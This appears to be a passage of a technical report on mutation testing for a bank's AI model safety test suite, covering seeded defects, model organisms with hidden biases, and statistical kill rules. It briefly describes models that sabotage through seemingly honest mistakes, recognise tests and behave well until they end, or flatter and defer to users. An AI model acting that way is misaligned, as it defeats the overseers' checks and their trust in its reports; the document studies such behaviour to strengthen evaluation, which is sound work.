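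The error could go either way. The investigator agent had to name the behaviour, while a suite only has to detect a change. Summaries of the increasingly excitable model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy and failed. A suite with a rule about tone might have killed that mutant. However, a fixed suite can't choose its next prompt based on earlier responses. The agent reliably discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff only with a tool that made the model write messages from imaginary users. Some of those users worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to test. A fixed suite could catch the favouritism only if someone had thought beforehand to include a prompt in which an Anthropic researcher asks for feedback.

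One configuration in AuditBench comes closer to a fixed suite. Petri, an auditing tool, ran conversations from a standard set of 106 starting instructions, and the agent read summaries of 50 of those conversations. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent identified a model that defers to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But in only 37 runs did it identify a model that withholds information to protect animals, compared with 60 using chat alone. Many of Petri's standard instructions set up opportunities for serious sabotage, and they were not designed to cover all 14 behaviours. Any fixed list of prompts has this limitation, regardless of length.

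The lesson about averages applies directly to a suite, because a pass rate is an average. The bank should therefore look at each failure before it looks at the rate. Treutlein and colleagues warn that even checking each failure won't catch sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, because no single transcript would be incriminating and only lower average performance might reveal it. They also note that a model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A fixed suite could be easier to recognise than an audit that changes.

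The AuditBench models can be reused most directly. Sheshadri and colleagues released them with the training data, so a tester can run a suite on them as ready-made mutants. The baseline would be the original Llama model with the same system prompt. The score would cover only the 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as a bias about AI regulation, may be irrelevant to a bank, but flattery and deference to mistaken customers are relevant.

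### When a fine-tune is worth the cost

For most items on the bank's list, a prompt edit is the better choice. It takes minutes, changes one known thing, and can be applied again after the supplier upgrades the model. A fine-tune needs training material, computing time, a control and secure storage, and the bank has to repeat the training for each new model. If the real failure would be a lost identity rule, deleting that rule from the prompt is also more realistic than fine-tuning.

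A fine-tune is worth the expense when the failure would come from training, as it did with GPT-4o. The bank doesn't control its supplier's training, but it decides whether to accept an update, and its suite may be the only check before customers use the new model. The bank also needs a fine-tune to test its 120 prompts about harmful requests if the assistant keeps refusing them no matter what its system prompt allows.

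It makes sense for the bank to start by adding "Agree with the customer's plans" to the prompt and running the suite, since this costs less than fine-tuning. If the suite misses such an obvious defect, it will probably miss a subtler one too, and the bank should write better tests before paying for any training. If the suite catches it, a fine-tune with a milder form of the same tendency would test the suite harder and be more informative.

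Some deployers can't make the fine-tune they need because their supplier doesn't offer training or forbids using it for this purpose. They can instead weaken an open model and compare it with the original. This tests the suite's prompts and judge, but doesn't show how the supplier's model would behave with the same defect.

A bank that already fine-tunes its assistant has the strongest reason to mutate weights, and DeepCrime's approach suits it well. If the bank trains on past conversations between customers and staff, a faulty export might leave out every conversation in which an employee refused to discuss an account. The tester can leave out the same conversations, repeat the bank's usual training and run the suite on the resulting model. This mutant reproduces a mistake the bank could really make, and creating it takes one ordinary training run.

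## Checking that each mutant has the intended defect

A label such as "identity rule deleted" describes the tester's change, but the assistant may behave exactly as before. The tester therefore has to run each mutant and confirm its defect before counting it in the score. Mutants can mislead the tester in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example at the bank | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mutant behaves like the baseline | The account tool still enforces the deleted identity rule | Run an activation probe on both | Repair it, and exclude it only if there is a known reason why the defect has no effect |
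| Almost any test kills it | A badly truncated prompt leaves an assistant that can't answer questions about fees | Ask ordinary questions | Weaken the defect, or report the mutant separately if the breakdown could really happen |
| Unrelated damage gets it killed | A fine-tune meant to endorse risky plans also forgets which company it works for | Test other behaviour and general ability | Retrain it, or exclude it |
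| The defect needs conditions that no probe has created | The identity check lapses only when a caller mentions a death in the family | Write probes from the text of the edit or the training data | Keep it if a new probe succeeds, and otherwise report it separately as unconfirmed |

### What a failed activation probe proves

Rehan's activation probes looked for a particular tool call, a phrase in the reply or a value in a structured field. But no number of failed probes can prove that a mutant is equivalent. With ordinary code, a tester can sometimes tell whether a mutant is equivalent by reasoning about the altered line. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody can read that way, customers can type anything, and the same message can get different replies. Strictly, hardly any prompt edit is equivalent, since changing one word slightly shifts the model's word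 probabilities. The tester needs a looser definition, in which a mutant counts as equivalent if its rate of bad behaviour is within a chosen margin of the baseline's.

A sample can only put a limit on that rate. If the defect appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that it appears in none of n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1% and n is 50, that chance is 61%. Fifty conversations without the defect rule out only rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence, and only for conversations like those sampled.

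If a probe doesn't detect the defect, the edit may have had no effect, something else in the configuration may be preventing the failure, or the probe may be too weak. Testers can check for a weak probe by running it on a more extreme version of the defect. For example, if the bank's probe for a weakened identity rule finds nothing, the tester can run it on an assistant whose prompt includes "Never check anyone's identity". If that assistant doesn't leak anything either, the probe may be faulty, perhaps because the test account is empty. If it does leak, the probe works and the weakened wording probably makes little difference.

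Running a mutant is a much better check than reading its edit. Three of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's operators respectively make a tool fail, swap two agents' instructions and clear one agent's instructions. These changes don't alter the lists of agents, permissions and handoffs, so a program that compared only those lists would classify all 174 such mutants as equivalent to the original. When they ran the mutants, 142 changed the outcome of at least one test.

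A mutation that sounds drastic can also have no effect. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, found that one tool's layer-removal operator made no difference to a digit-reading network's predictions. The operator could remove only dropout layers, which are inactive after training.

Language models can identify many equivalent mutants of ordinary code. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports a detector that, combined with some simple rules, found 96% of equivalent mutants and was right 95% of the time when it called one equivalent. But the task was fairly easy, because most of the mutants either changed the program obviously or changed something harmless such as a comment. It is much harder to tell whether a particular model treats "should" as weaker than "must", and the only way to find out is to run the assistant.

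Testers should also not assume that a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original. For *LLMorpheus* (2024), two researchers examined up to 50 surviving code mutants in each project by hand. They found that 78% of the survivors written by a language model, and 92% of those from a rule-based tool, were not equivalent, so the tests had missed real changes.

Some edits are meant to be equivalent, such as the synonym swaps and reordered instructions in *AgentAssay*, and a well-designed agent should not react to them. They don't belong in the mutation score, but they are useful controls. If the bank rewords its greeting and the suite reports a safety failure, either the assistant is fragile or the suite raises false alarms.

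### Exclusions that hide blind spots

Leaving out inactive mutants is fair if they are equivalent to the original model. But the same people often write both the probes and the suite, and they are likely to overlook the same things in each. If nobody at the bank thinks of callers who report a death in the family, both the probes and the suite will miss the mutant's exception for those callers. The tester then excludes the mutant as inactive, which raises the score when the gap in the suite should have lowered it.

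For prompt and policy edits, the tester can avoid most of this by writing the probe from the altered text. An exception for bereaved callers, for example, needs a probe with a bereaved caller. To trigger some defects, the probe also needs a loaded account, an hour's pause or a third request after two refusals.

Fine-tuned mutants are harder to check because the model may not have learned the condition that the tester intended. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that other researchers had trained to take on Hitler's identity. The model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A tester who only asked the model about itself would have confirmed the defect but missed that it also affected answers about the user.

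The bank should therefore exclude a mutant only if it can explain why the defect has no effect, for example because the account tool refuses the request. Any other inactive mutant is unconfirmed. Suppose the three mutants that the bank excluded were all unconfirmed. Its score would be 67% (18 of 27) if they were equivalent, but 60% (18 of 30) if they were real defects that the suite missed. The bank should report both figures.

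The suite may also kill a mutant that the probe could not activate. Putting only these killed mutants back in the score would raise it. The tester should instead write a new probe for every unconfirmed mutant, whether or not the suite killed it, and reinstate those in which the new probe finds the defect.

### When the baseline already misbehaves

A probe can also fail because the baseline has the same defect. This happened in December 2025, when *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested the Anthropic tool of the same name, which measures one behaviour at a time. One model invents scenarios from a description of the behaviour, and another plays the user in them. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a score of 7 or more counts as an instance.

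To validate the tool, Gupta and colleagues wrote ten system prompts that each gave a Claude model a different quirk, such as flattery or steadily rising enthusiasm. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated the comparison three times. The models that played the user and judged the conversations had no access to the prompt that created the quirk.

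Nine of the ten quirky models scored well above their baselines. The exception was the self-promotion model. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the baseline promoted itself about as often, even without the extra prompt.

If the bank seeded a tendency to push its own products and found that the baseline assistant already had it, it would have found a gap in the suite, because the baseline passed all 200 prompts. That gap matters more than the mutant's status. The bank should fix the baseline and write a test for the behaviour before seeding the defect again.

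The bank should also expect more such overlap than one case in ten. Gupta and colleagues normally used Claude Sonnet 4 as the baseline, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 for any quirk that Sonnet 4 was known to have. That was reasonable for checking whether Bloom works, but the bank can't switch baselines because it has to use the same model its customers use.

Bloom's results also depended on which model played the user. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios for three of the quirks. For rising enthusiasm, the gap between the quirky model and its baseline was about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and about six points with the others. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have excluded an active mutant. Before excluding a mutant, the bank should repeat the probe with a different model playing the customer.

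Even an active defect may appear only some of the time. In one set of conversations, one of the ten quirky models scored 7 or more in 24% and 3 or less in 60%. A suite with a single relevant prompt would miss a defect like that about three times in four, so the tester should record how often each mutant misbehaves.

These quirks were broad, and the prompts described them directly. Success with nine of them is good evidence that a probe can confirm an obvious defect, but weak evidence that it would detect a change from "must" to "should".

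### Mutants that almost any test would kill

If the tester cuts the bank's prompt after its first sentence, the assistant no longer knows the bank's fees, products or rules. Almost any test will fail, so killing this mutant reveals little about the quality of the suite. *muPRL* (2024), which applies mutation testing to models that learn by trial and error, classes a mutant as trivial if it fails in over 90% of test situations. It excludes these mutants because they raise the score without distinguishing good tests from bad ones.

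The bank needs a slightly different rule, because a mutant with a severe safety defect can also fail every test that concerns that defect. If all eight prompts from unverified callers expose the deleted identity rule, the suite has detected the defect and the mutant should stay. A mutant is trivial if it also fails tests unrelated to its defect, such as questions about opening hours. Truncation can happen by accident, so the bank may still want to confirm that its suite detects it, but it should report that result outside the main score.

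The tester can often make a trivial mutant usable by weakening its defect. Kim and colleagues object to a fixed limit on how badly a mutant may perform, because the wrong limit can reject every mutant or leave only equivalent ones. Their method instead uses binary search, as DeepCrime does, to find the right strength for the defect. If the bank's fine-tune misbehaves everywhere after training on 1,600 bad conversations, the tester can try 800, and then 400 or 1,200 depending on the result. The tester should guide this search with an activation probe, because using the suite would fit the mutants to the tests.

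Mutants made with the same recipe may differ in strength. When Kim and colleagues applied the same random change twice to one digit-reading network, the two mutants differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. They therefore make more copies until the average performance is stable. Training many copies of a language model is too expensive, so whoever builds the bank should probe every copy they train and save the exact weights of the one they accept.

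### Fine-tunes with unrelated damage

A weakened fine-tune can have its intended defect and still be a bad mutant if the training also introduces other defects. Suppose the bank trains a model to endorse risky investments, and the model also stops identifying itself as the bank's assistant. The suite may kill this mutant with a question about who it works for, and the kill will count as detecting bad financial advice.

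Evidence from 2026 suggests that this sort of damage is common. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and a judge sorted the answers to each question into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread of answers by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. The value e^H is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly into two groups.

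Sixteen ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on code with security flaws, a model well known from misalignment research, averaged about 2.4. When Graham and colleagues asked it who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

A standard ability test would not have exposed most of these problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94% and most of its fine-tunes scored about the same, though the two least coherent lost 16 and 20 points. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice of questions may favour ordinary chat models, which are trained to answer such questions consistently. Even so, five identities would be a serious problem in a mutant meant to have one defect.

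Other measures gave similar results. Tests of released model organisms in June 2026 found that most had lost some preference coherence, meaning that their choices between options were less consistent with one another than the original model's. They also followed instructions less reliably, although most still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Some mutants had broken reasoning. One AuditBench behaviour, deference to mistaken users, was also trained into Qwen3-14B, which normally thinks in a marked section before it answers. The original model used that section properly every time, but the fine-tuned version did so only 56% of the time, probably because its training examples contained no thinking. A suite that inspects reasoning could kill the mutant for this flaw rather than for its deference, though the flaw would matter little in a suite that judges only final answers.

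Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that such models must have the intended behaviour, keep their general abilities, and produce natural output. In one of their tests for naturalness, they show a judge sample reasoning from the fine-tuned model and the original, then ask which of the two produced a new piece of reasoning. They count the reasoning as natural if the judge does no better than chance.

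They first examined 80 released models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no, for instance about whether to buy a car. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, these models scored 86% as high as the original model. They scored only 47% on naturalness of reasoning, where 100% means the judge can't tthe two models apart. Some had learned to answer with a single word and gave no explanation when asked for one. Retraining with a different method on the same rules largely fixed these problems.

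Wang and colleagues then trained their own models to answer medical questions with a bias about the patient's sex, age or race. They measured each bias on cases with the triggering feature and on matching cases without it. For the age bias, a model passed if it chose aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of the others. The original model chose it for about 30% of young patients and 23% of the others. Across the three biases, only 163 of 603 trained models met their targets, so a tester should expect to need several attempts.

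The table compares the models that passed the check for the age bias. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce chosen answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. Merging averages the fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's, which weakens the change.

| Training method | Models that passed | Medical accuracy, as a share of the original's | Naturalness of reasoning |
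|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 of 36 | 74% | 95% |
| Supervised, with ordinary chats added | 3 of 36 | 71% | 80% |
| Preference training | 8 of 36 | 88% | 97% |
| Preference, with ordinary chats added | 10 of 36 | 94% | 88% |
| Preference, then merging | 13 of 135 | 92% | 96% |

Preference training preserved more medical knowledge than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases. Moderate merging helped further. In one model, keeping 80% of the change left the bias about as strong as before, while keeping 60% or less weakened it too much to pass.

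There is conflicting advice on whether to add ordinary chats to the training data. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, adding them restored the coherence of models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics. But in all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, it made reasoning less natural, because the models picked up features of the chats' style, such as bullet points. The bank could probably avoid the worst of this by using chats produced by its own baseline, so that the style matches.

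Wang and colleagues studied small models and caution that their measures are only proxies for realism. A tester who trains a mutant purely to score well on these measures could make it unnatural in some other way.

### An acceptance checklist

The bank can turn these findings into four requirements. There are no agreed thresholds, so those in the table are only a starting point.

| Requirement | How to measure it | Threshold |
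|---|---|---|
| The defect is present at a measured rate | Run 50 conversations that should trigger it and 50 that differ only in lacking the trigger, on both the mutant and the baseline | A clear rise over the baseline with the trigger, and none without it |
| Other behaviour is unchanged | Send 200 ordinary customer requests that are not in the suite | No clear rise in failures |
| Capability is retained | Use one general test and a set of the bank's own tasks | At least 95% of the baseline's score on each |
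| Reasoning is natural | Ask a judge to tell the mutant's reasoning from the baseline's on problems that both solve | The judge is right no more than 60% of the time |

The first threshold is deliberately low, because a mutant that leaks an account in 15% of conversations may test the suite better than one that leaks in all of them. If the baseline leaks in none of 50 conversations, the mutant must leak in at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A defect without a trigger, such as a general tendency to flatter, needs only the comparison with the baseline.

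For 30 mutants, the first check alone takes 6,000 conversations. Prompt and policy edits don't alter the weights, so a brief check of capability and reasoning is usually enough for them. A fine-tune needs all four checks, and the control trained on harmless conversations should go through the last three. If the control fails too, the training method is causing the damage, and the bank should change the method before making more mutants.

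The bank should set its thresholds and the number of repair attempts before running the suite, because a tester who already knows which mutants survived will easily find something wrong with them.

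## Deciding whether the suite has detected a mutant

Once the bank has accepted its mutants, it can run the suite on them. The simplest rule, which Rehan used, counts a mutant as killed if at least one test fails, but an undamaged assistant can also fail a test by chance. Suppose the bank's unaltered assistant fails each of the 200 prompts in 1% of runs. The chance that an identical copy fails at least one test is then 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, so the suite would score about 87% on mutants that have nothing wrong with them.

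The assistant's earlier record of 200 passes doesn't rule out a 1% failure rate. An assistant with that rate gets through the whole suite without a failure 13% of the time.

Published tests show that this variation is common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a prompt by a single reply gave the wrong label for 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more before a decision to deploy. Even with more samples, a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't give a failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly objects that benchmarks with one reply per prompt can't estimate how many failures to expect under sustained use. A usable definition of a kill has to compare how often the mutant and the baseline fail.

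### Three ways to define a kill

*AgentAssay* defines when a mutant counts as killed for agents whose behaviour varies. Its twelve mutation operators include the synonym swaps and reordered instructions mentioned earlier. Others delete an instruction, add irrelevant text, remove or misdescribe a tool, substitute another model, or cut and shuffle the documents the agent receives. The tester runs each scenario n times on both the original agent and the mutant. The mutant is killed if it meets any of three conditions on at least one scenario.

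One condition is a changed verdict. The tester computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with a required pass rate θ:

```
pass          if the lower end of the interval is at least θ
fail          if the upper end is below θ
inconclusive  otherwise
```

Taken literally, the rule counts any change of verdict as a kill, which is too generous. If θ is 85%, then 180 passes in 200 runs give "pass" and 179 give "inconclusive", so one extra failure could kill an identical copy of the original. Counting only changes from "pass" to "fail" is safer. This version also matches what happens at release, because a mutant that still gets a "pass" would reach customers.

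Another condition is a significant difference in pass rates that is also large enough to matter:

|p̂(baseline) − p̂(mutant)| ≥ δ and p-value < α

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate, δ is the smallest difference the tester cares about, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same true failure rate. A safety suite should count only a rise in failures as a detection, since the bank has no reason to stop a release when a mutant breaks fewer rules than the baseline.

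The broadest condition is a change in the distribution of outputs, which can happen even if the pass rate stays the same. Suppose unverified callers ask the bank's assistant for a balance 100 times. The baseline asks for identification 80 times and passes the caller to a colleague 20 times, while the mutant asks for identification 60 times and passes the caller on 40 times. If the versions behaved alike, the expected counts would be 70 and 30 for each. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four counts and comes to 9.5. A value at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. But neither version leaked anything, so counting this as a kill would credit the suite for detecting a change that its own safety rules allow. A harmless synonym could earn it the same credit. The bank should use this condition to find mutants worth a closer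 look and leave it out of the score.

Researchers first defined kills statistically for networks that the tester retrains. *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* (Jahangirova and Tonella, 2019) counts a mutant as killed if its accuracy differs from the original's with p < 0.05 and a Cohen's d of at least 0.2. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by their typical spread across training runs. The study used 20 or 25 runs of each configuration.

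They compared this rule with fixed limits on the drop in accuracy, which gave inconsistent results. When they removed 75% of the training images of the digit 0, the statistical rule counted the mutant as killed. A limit of one percentage point didn't count it as killed until they had removed 99%, and then only in 21 of 25 runs. On a set of small photographs, the same limit was too sensitive and counted some mutants as killed even though they had so few wrong labels that the statistical rule found no effect.

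The rule's minimum effect size, a d of 0.2, excludes nothing, because with 20 runs on each side a difference needs a d of about 0.64 to be significant. The minimum is also hard to interpret for a safety suite. If the bank's baseline averages two failures per run of the suite, a d of 0.2 is about 0.3 of a failure. The bank would do better to state its minimum in percentage points.

Even with repeated training, the verdict can depend on chance. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with different sets of trained copies and found that two users could reach opposite verdicts on the same mutation. If the bank has only one copy of a weakened fine-tune, the verdict applies to that copy and not to the training recipe.

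### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the baseline breaks a rule in 2% of runs and the bank wants to detect any defect that raises this to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the defect, known as the power. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b(1 − b) + m(1 − m)] / (m − b)²

Here b and m are the violation rates of the baseline and the mutant, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a one-sided 5% risk and 80% power. The result is 2.487² × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064, or about 106 runs. The approximation is rough when violations are this rare, and an exact test needs about 130 runs.

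Testers should calculate the number of runs themselves. *AgentAssay* gives 109 as the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point drop from a 90% pass rate, with a two-sided false-alarm risk of 5% and 90% power. But its formula gives (1.960 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01, or about 190. With 109 runs, the power would be about 69%.

The 106 runs are for a single comparison. If the bank compares all 200 prompts separately at the 5% level, an identical copy has up to 200 chances to look different. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.025% for each prompt. This raises z₁ to 3.481, and the bank then needs about 320 runs of each prompt on each version, or nearly two million conversations for 30 mutants and the baseline. *AgentAssay* applies a slightly less strict correction when it combines scenarios into a release decision, but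 its definition of a kill doesn't include one.

Making fewer comparisons requires far fewer conversations. If the bank sorts its prompts into ten groups by the rule they test and compares group totals, the risk for each comparison is 0.5% and about 200 runs per group are enough. The whole analysis then takes about 62,000 conversations. If that is still too many, the bank should probably cut the number of mutants before the number of runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) presents reviewers with the same choice, between running five models once each and getting a sounder estimate by running one model five times.

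### Defects that affect only a few prompts

Group totals work well only if the defect affects most of the group. Suppose a defect raises the violation rate to 50% on four of the 200 prompts and leaves the others at 1%. The expected number of violations in one run of the suite rises from 2 to about 4, and the pass rate falls from 99% to 98%. Even if the bank knew the baseline's rate exactly, it would need at least six violations for significance at the 5% level, and this mutant would produce that many only about 18% of the time. But running each affected prompt ten times would give about 20 violations in 40 runs, where the baseline would usually give none or one. In the group total, the other 196 prompts dilute this evidence, much as averaging did in Anthropic's saboteur audit.

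Dilution can even make a larger suite look worse. In *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) applied a rule like Jahangirova and Tonella's to a digit-reading network with growing sets of test images. One mutant was killed with 800 images but not with 900, because the original and mutated networks handled the extra images alike, which reduced the average difference between them.

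Their solution is to test each input separately. Suppose 20 copies of the original and 20 of the mutant are tested on the same image, and 17 originals and 11 mutants get it right. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of 0.082, so this image doesn't kill the mutant. If 18 originals were correct, the p-value would be 0.031 and the image would kill it. One such image is enough, so adding images can never undo a kill. *UAMTERS* (2026), which tests the vision systems of robots, also requires a significant difference on only one test case.

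Those p-values are two-sided. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the mutant does worse, gives 0.041 in the first case, so the image kills the mutant under that test. In a case like this, a tester who chooses between the two tests after seeing the counts can decide whether the mutant counts as killed.

The method also has no correction for the number of inputs, so false kills become more likely as the test set grows. A Bonferroni correction would fix that but bring back the original problem, because each added test makes the limit stricter for all the others. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tester can require several killing inputs instead of one. That reduces false kills but would also miss a mutant whose defect only one prompt can expose, such as the exception for bereaved callers.

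The majority vote of three runs that Kahani and Bagherzadeh used would greatly reduce the bank's false kills. A prompt with a 1% violation rate fails at least two of three runs about 0.03% of the time, so an identical copy would fail at least one of 200 votes only about 6% of the time, compared with 87% for single runs. But a vote also hides real defects that appear in fewer than half of conversations. If a prompt exposes a leak in 30% of runs, the chance of at least two leaks in three runs is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 22%. Adding runs makes this worse, and with nine the chance of a majority falls to 10%. The vote would therefore usually pass a prompt that leaks in three conversations out of ten, which would be a disaster for a bank.

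The bank can record the share of runs in which each prompt exposes the defect, as Ahmed and Makedonski do with retrained copies, instead of using a vote. If a prompt exposes the missing identity rule in 30% of runs, recording that figure is more useful than recording a failed vote, because it shows how often a single run before release would catch the defect.

The bank runs each prompt a few times, then reruns only those with a violation, many times each. This avoids most of the runs needed to repeat every prompt that often. Only the new runs count towards the verdict. Including the first runs would overstate the violation rate, because the bank chose these prompts for violations that may have occurred by chance.

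### When the judge is wrong

So far, every violation has been one that the suite recognised. In practice, a judge misses some violations and raises false alarms about safe replies. Suppose people check a sample of replies and find that the judge flags 80% of real violations and 3% of safe replies. A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, recovers the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in terms of failures:

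true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 10.7% of the mutant's replies, the estimate is (0.107 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 10%. If it flags 4.5% of the baseline's replies, the same calculation gives about 2%. The judge's errors shrink the 8-point gap to about 6 points and add false alarms for both versions. To detect the difference with the same risks as before, the bank needs about 227 runs per version instead of 106.

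The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this in the confidence interval. In the terms used here, the variance of the corrected rate v is approximately:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + v² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − a)²

Here f is the flagged rate in n replies, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. People have labelled m₀ safe replies and m₁ violations to estimate d and a. With 227 runs and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the bank's estimate for the mutant is 10% plus or minus 6.6 points. If the bank knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 5.2 points. Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most replies are safe, so most of the replies the bank labels should be safe ones.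 Lee and colleagues automate this choice by first labelling about ten replies of each kind, then using the results to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

A tester who only wants to know whether the mutant is worse can often skip the correction. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, identical versions will be flagged at the same rate on average, so a significant difference in flagged rates is still evidence of a real difference. But the judge's errors may change with the mutant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge treats them alike. A mutant might write longer, chattier replies, and the judge might flag 9% of its safe replies instead of 3%. The suite would then kill the mutant because of its style. If another mutant leaks only a payment to a pharmacy in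 an otherwise careful reply, the judge may miss most of its violations, and the suite could fail to kill it. The bank should have people label some replies from each kind of mutant as well as from the baseline.

Some newer correction methods give narrower intervals, but Lee and colleagues show that they can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the replies under test. This matters here because a good mutant breaks rules more often than the baseline. The 1978 formula stays accurate if only the share of violations changes, but not if the judge's error rates also change.

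When a judge flags nothing, no formula can put a limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reached this conclusion after studying judges of agents that handle customers' transactions, where one batch had a reported failure rate of zero. If the bank had labels showing that its judge detects 20% of violations, no flags in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 15%. Judging each reply several times, as *AgentAssay* recommends, smooths out random errors but won't reveal a kind of violation that the judge never recognises. Where a program can check for the violation directly, such as by searching for a canary value, the bank should use the program instead of the judge.

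### Stopping early

Many mutants are so bad that the verdict is clear long before the planned runs are finished. The bank can stop early, but it has to plan for this. If it checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time p falls below 0.05, an identical copy will look different about 14% of the time.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a solution from clinical trials. The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and applies the same stricter limit at each one, about 1.6% for five checks. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, this method reduced the evaluation needed by 80% for users who accept a margin of 2.5 points either way. A safety suite will save less if it needs a narrower margin to measure violation rates of 1% or 2%. The paper also includes a futility rule, which ends a test when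 a meaningful difference has become unlikely. The bank needs such a rule because otherwise every surviving mutant would use the full number of runs.

With Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to stop. Suppose the bank has measured the baseline thoroughly and found a violation rate of 2%, and a mutant matters if its rate is 10%. The score starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and each safe reply multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. With a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the mutant is killed if the score reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and survives if it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Two violations in the first seven runs are enough to kill the mutant, while it survives if the first 19 replies are all safe. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 23 runs on average if the mutant's rate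 is 10% and 26 if it is 2%.

Part of this saving comes from treating the baseline's rate as known, which is reasonable only if the bank has measured it well. If the true rate is 4%, the test kills an identical copy about one time in five, rather than the intended one time in 20.

*AgentAssay* uses Wald's test to decide whether a mutant has been killed, and its worked example again needs correcting. The example gives an average of 52 runs for a sound agent and 34 for a defective one, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for both. A test of fixed size for the same question would need about 102, so Wald's test saves close to half the runs. In the paper's experiments, the method stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. However, every agent passed every time, so the experiments show the saving for agents that never fail and provide little evidence about borderline mutants.

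The same experiments compared "fingerprints" of behaviour, such as which tools an agent used and how long its answers were. This reportedly detected changes 86% of the time when pass rates detected none. But the experiments with deliberately injected regressions were still in preparation, so nobody can yet tell how many of those detections were false alarms.

Wald's test can also be made more flexible by dropping the lower limit. The multipliers 5 and 0.92 are then e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the mutant is no worse than the baseline. For such a mutant, their product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the two tests are equivalent in this case. The bank could therefore stop on Friday, look at the score, and add more runs on Monday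 without invalidating the result.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build confidence intervals with the same property and use past results to choose the most informative question each time. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked as well or better, so a bank that is new to these methods loses little by starting with random selection.

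### A rule for the bank

The bank should write down its rule before it runs the suite on any mutant. The following version puts the calculations above together for its 200 prompts:

1. Fix the judge, the numbers of runs, the accepted risk and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Run every prompt 40 times on the baseline. These 8,000 conversations serve for all the mutants.
3. Run every prompt three times on the mutant. Run each prompt that produced a violation another 40 times, and discard the first three results.
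4. Count the mutant as killed if at least one retested prompt has a violation rate 15 points or more above the baseline's, and a one-sided Fisher test gives a p-value below 5% divided by the number of retested prompts. A person should read the flagged replies that decided the result.
5. For rules whose failure would do serious harm, run every prompt in the group 40 times and compare the totals as well. The eight identity prompts give 320 runs, enough to tell 2% from 10% even at the strict limit for 200 comparisons.
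6. Put unaltered copies of the baseline through steps 3 to 5 as if they were mutants.

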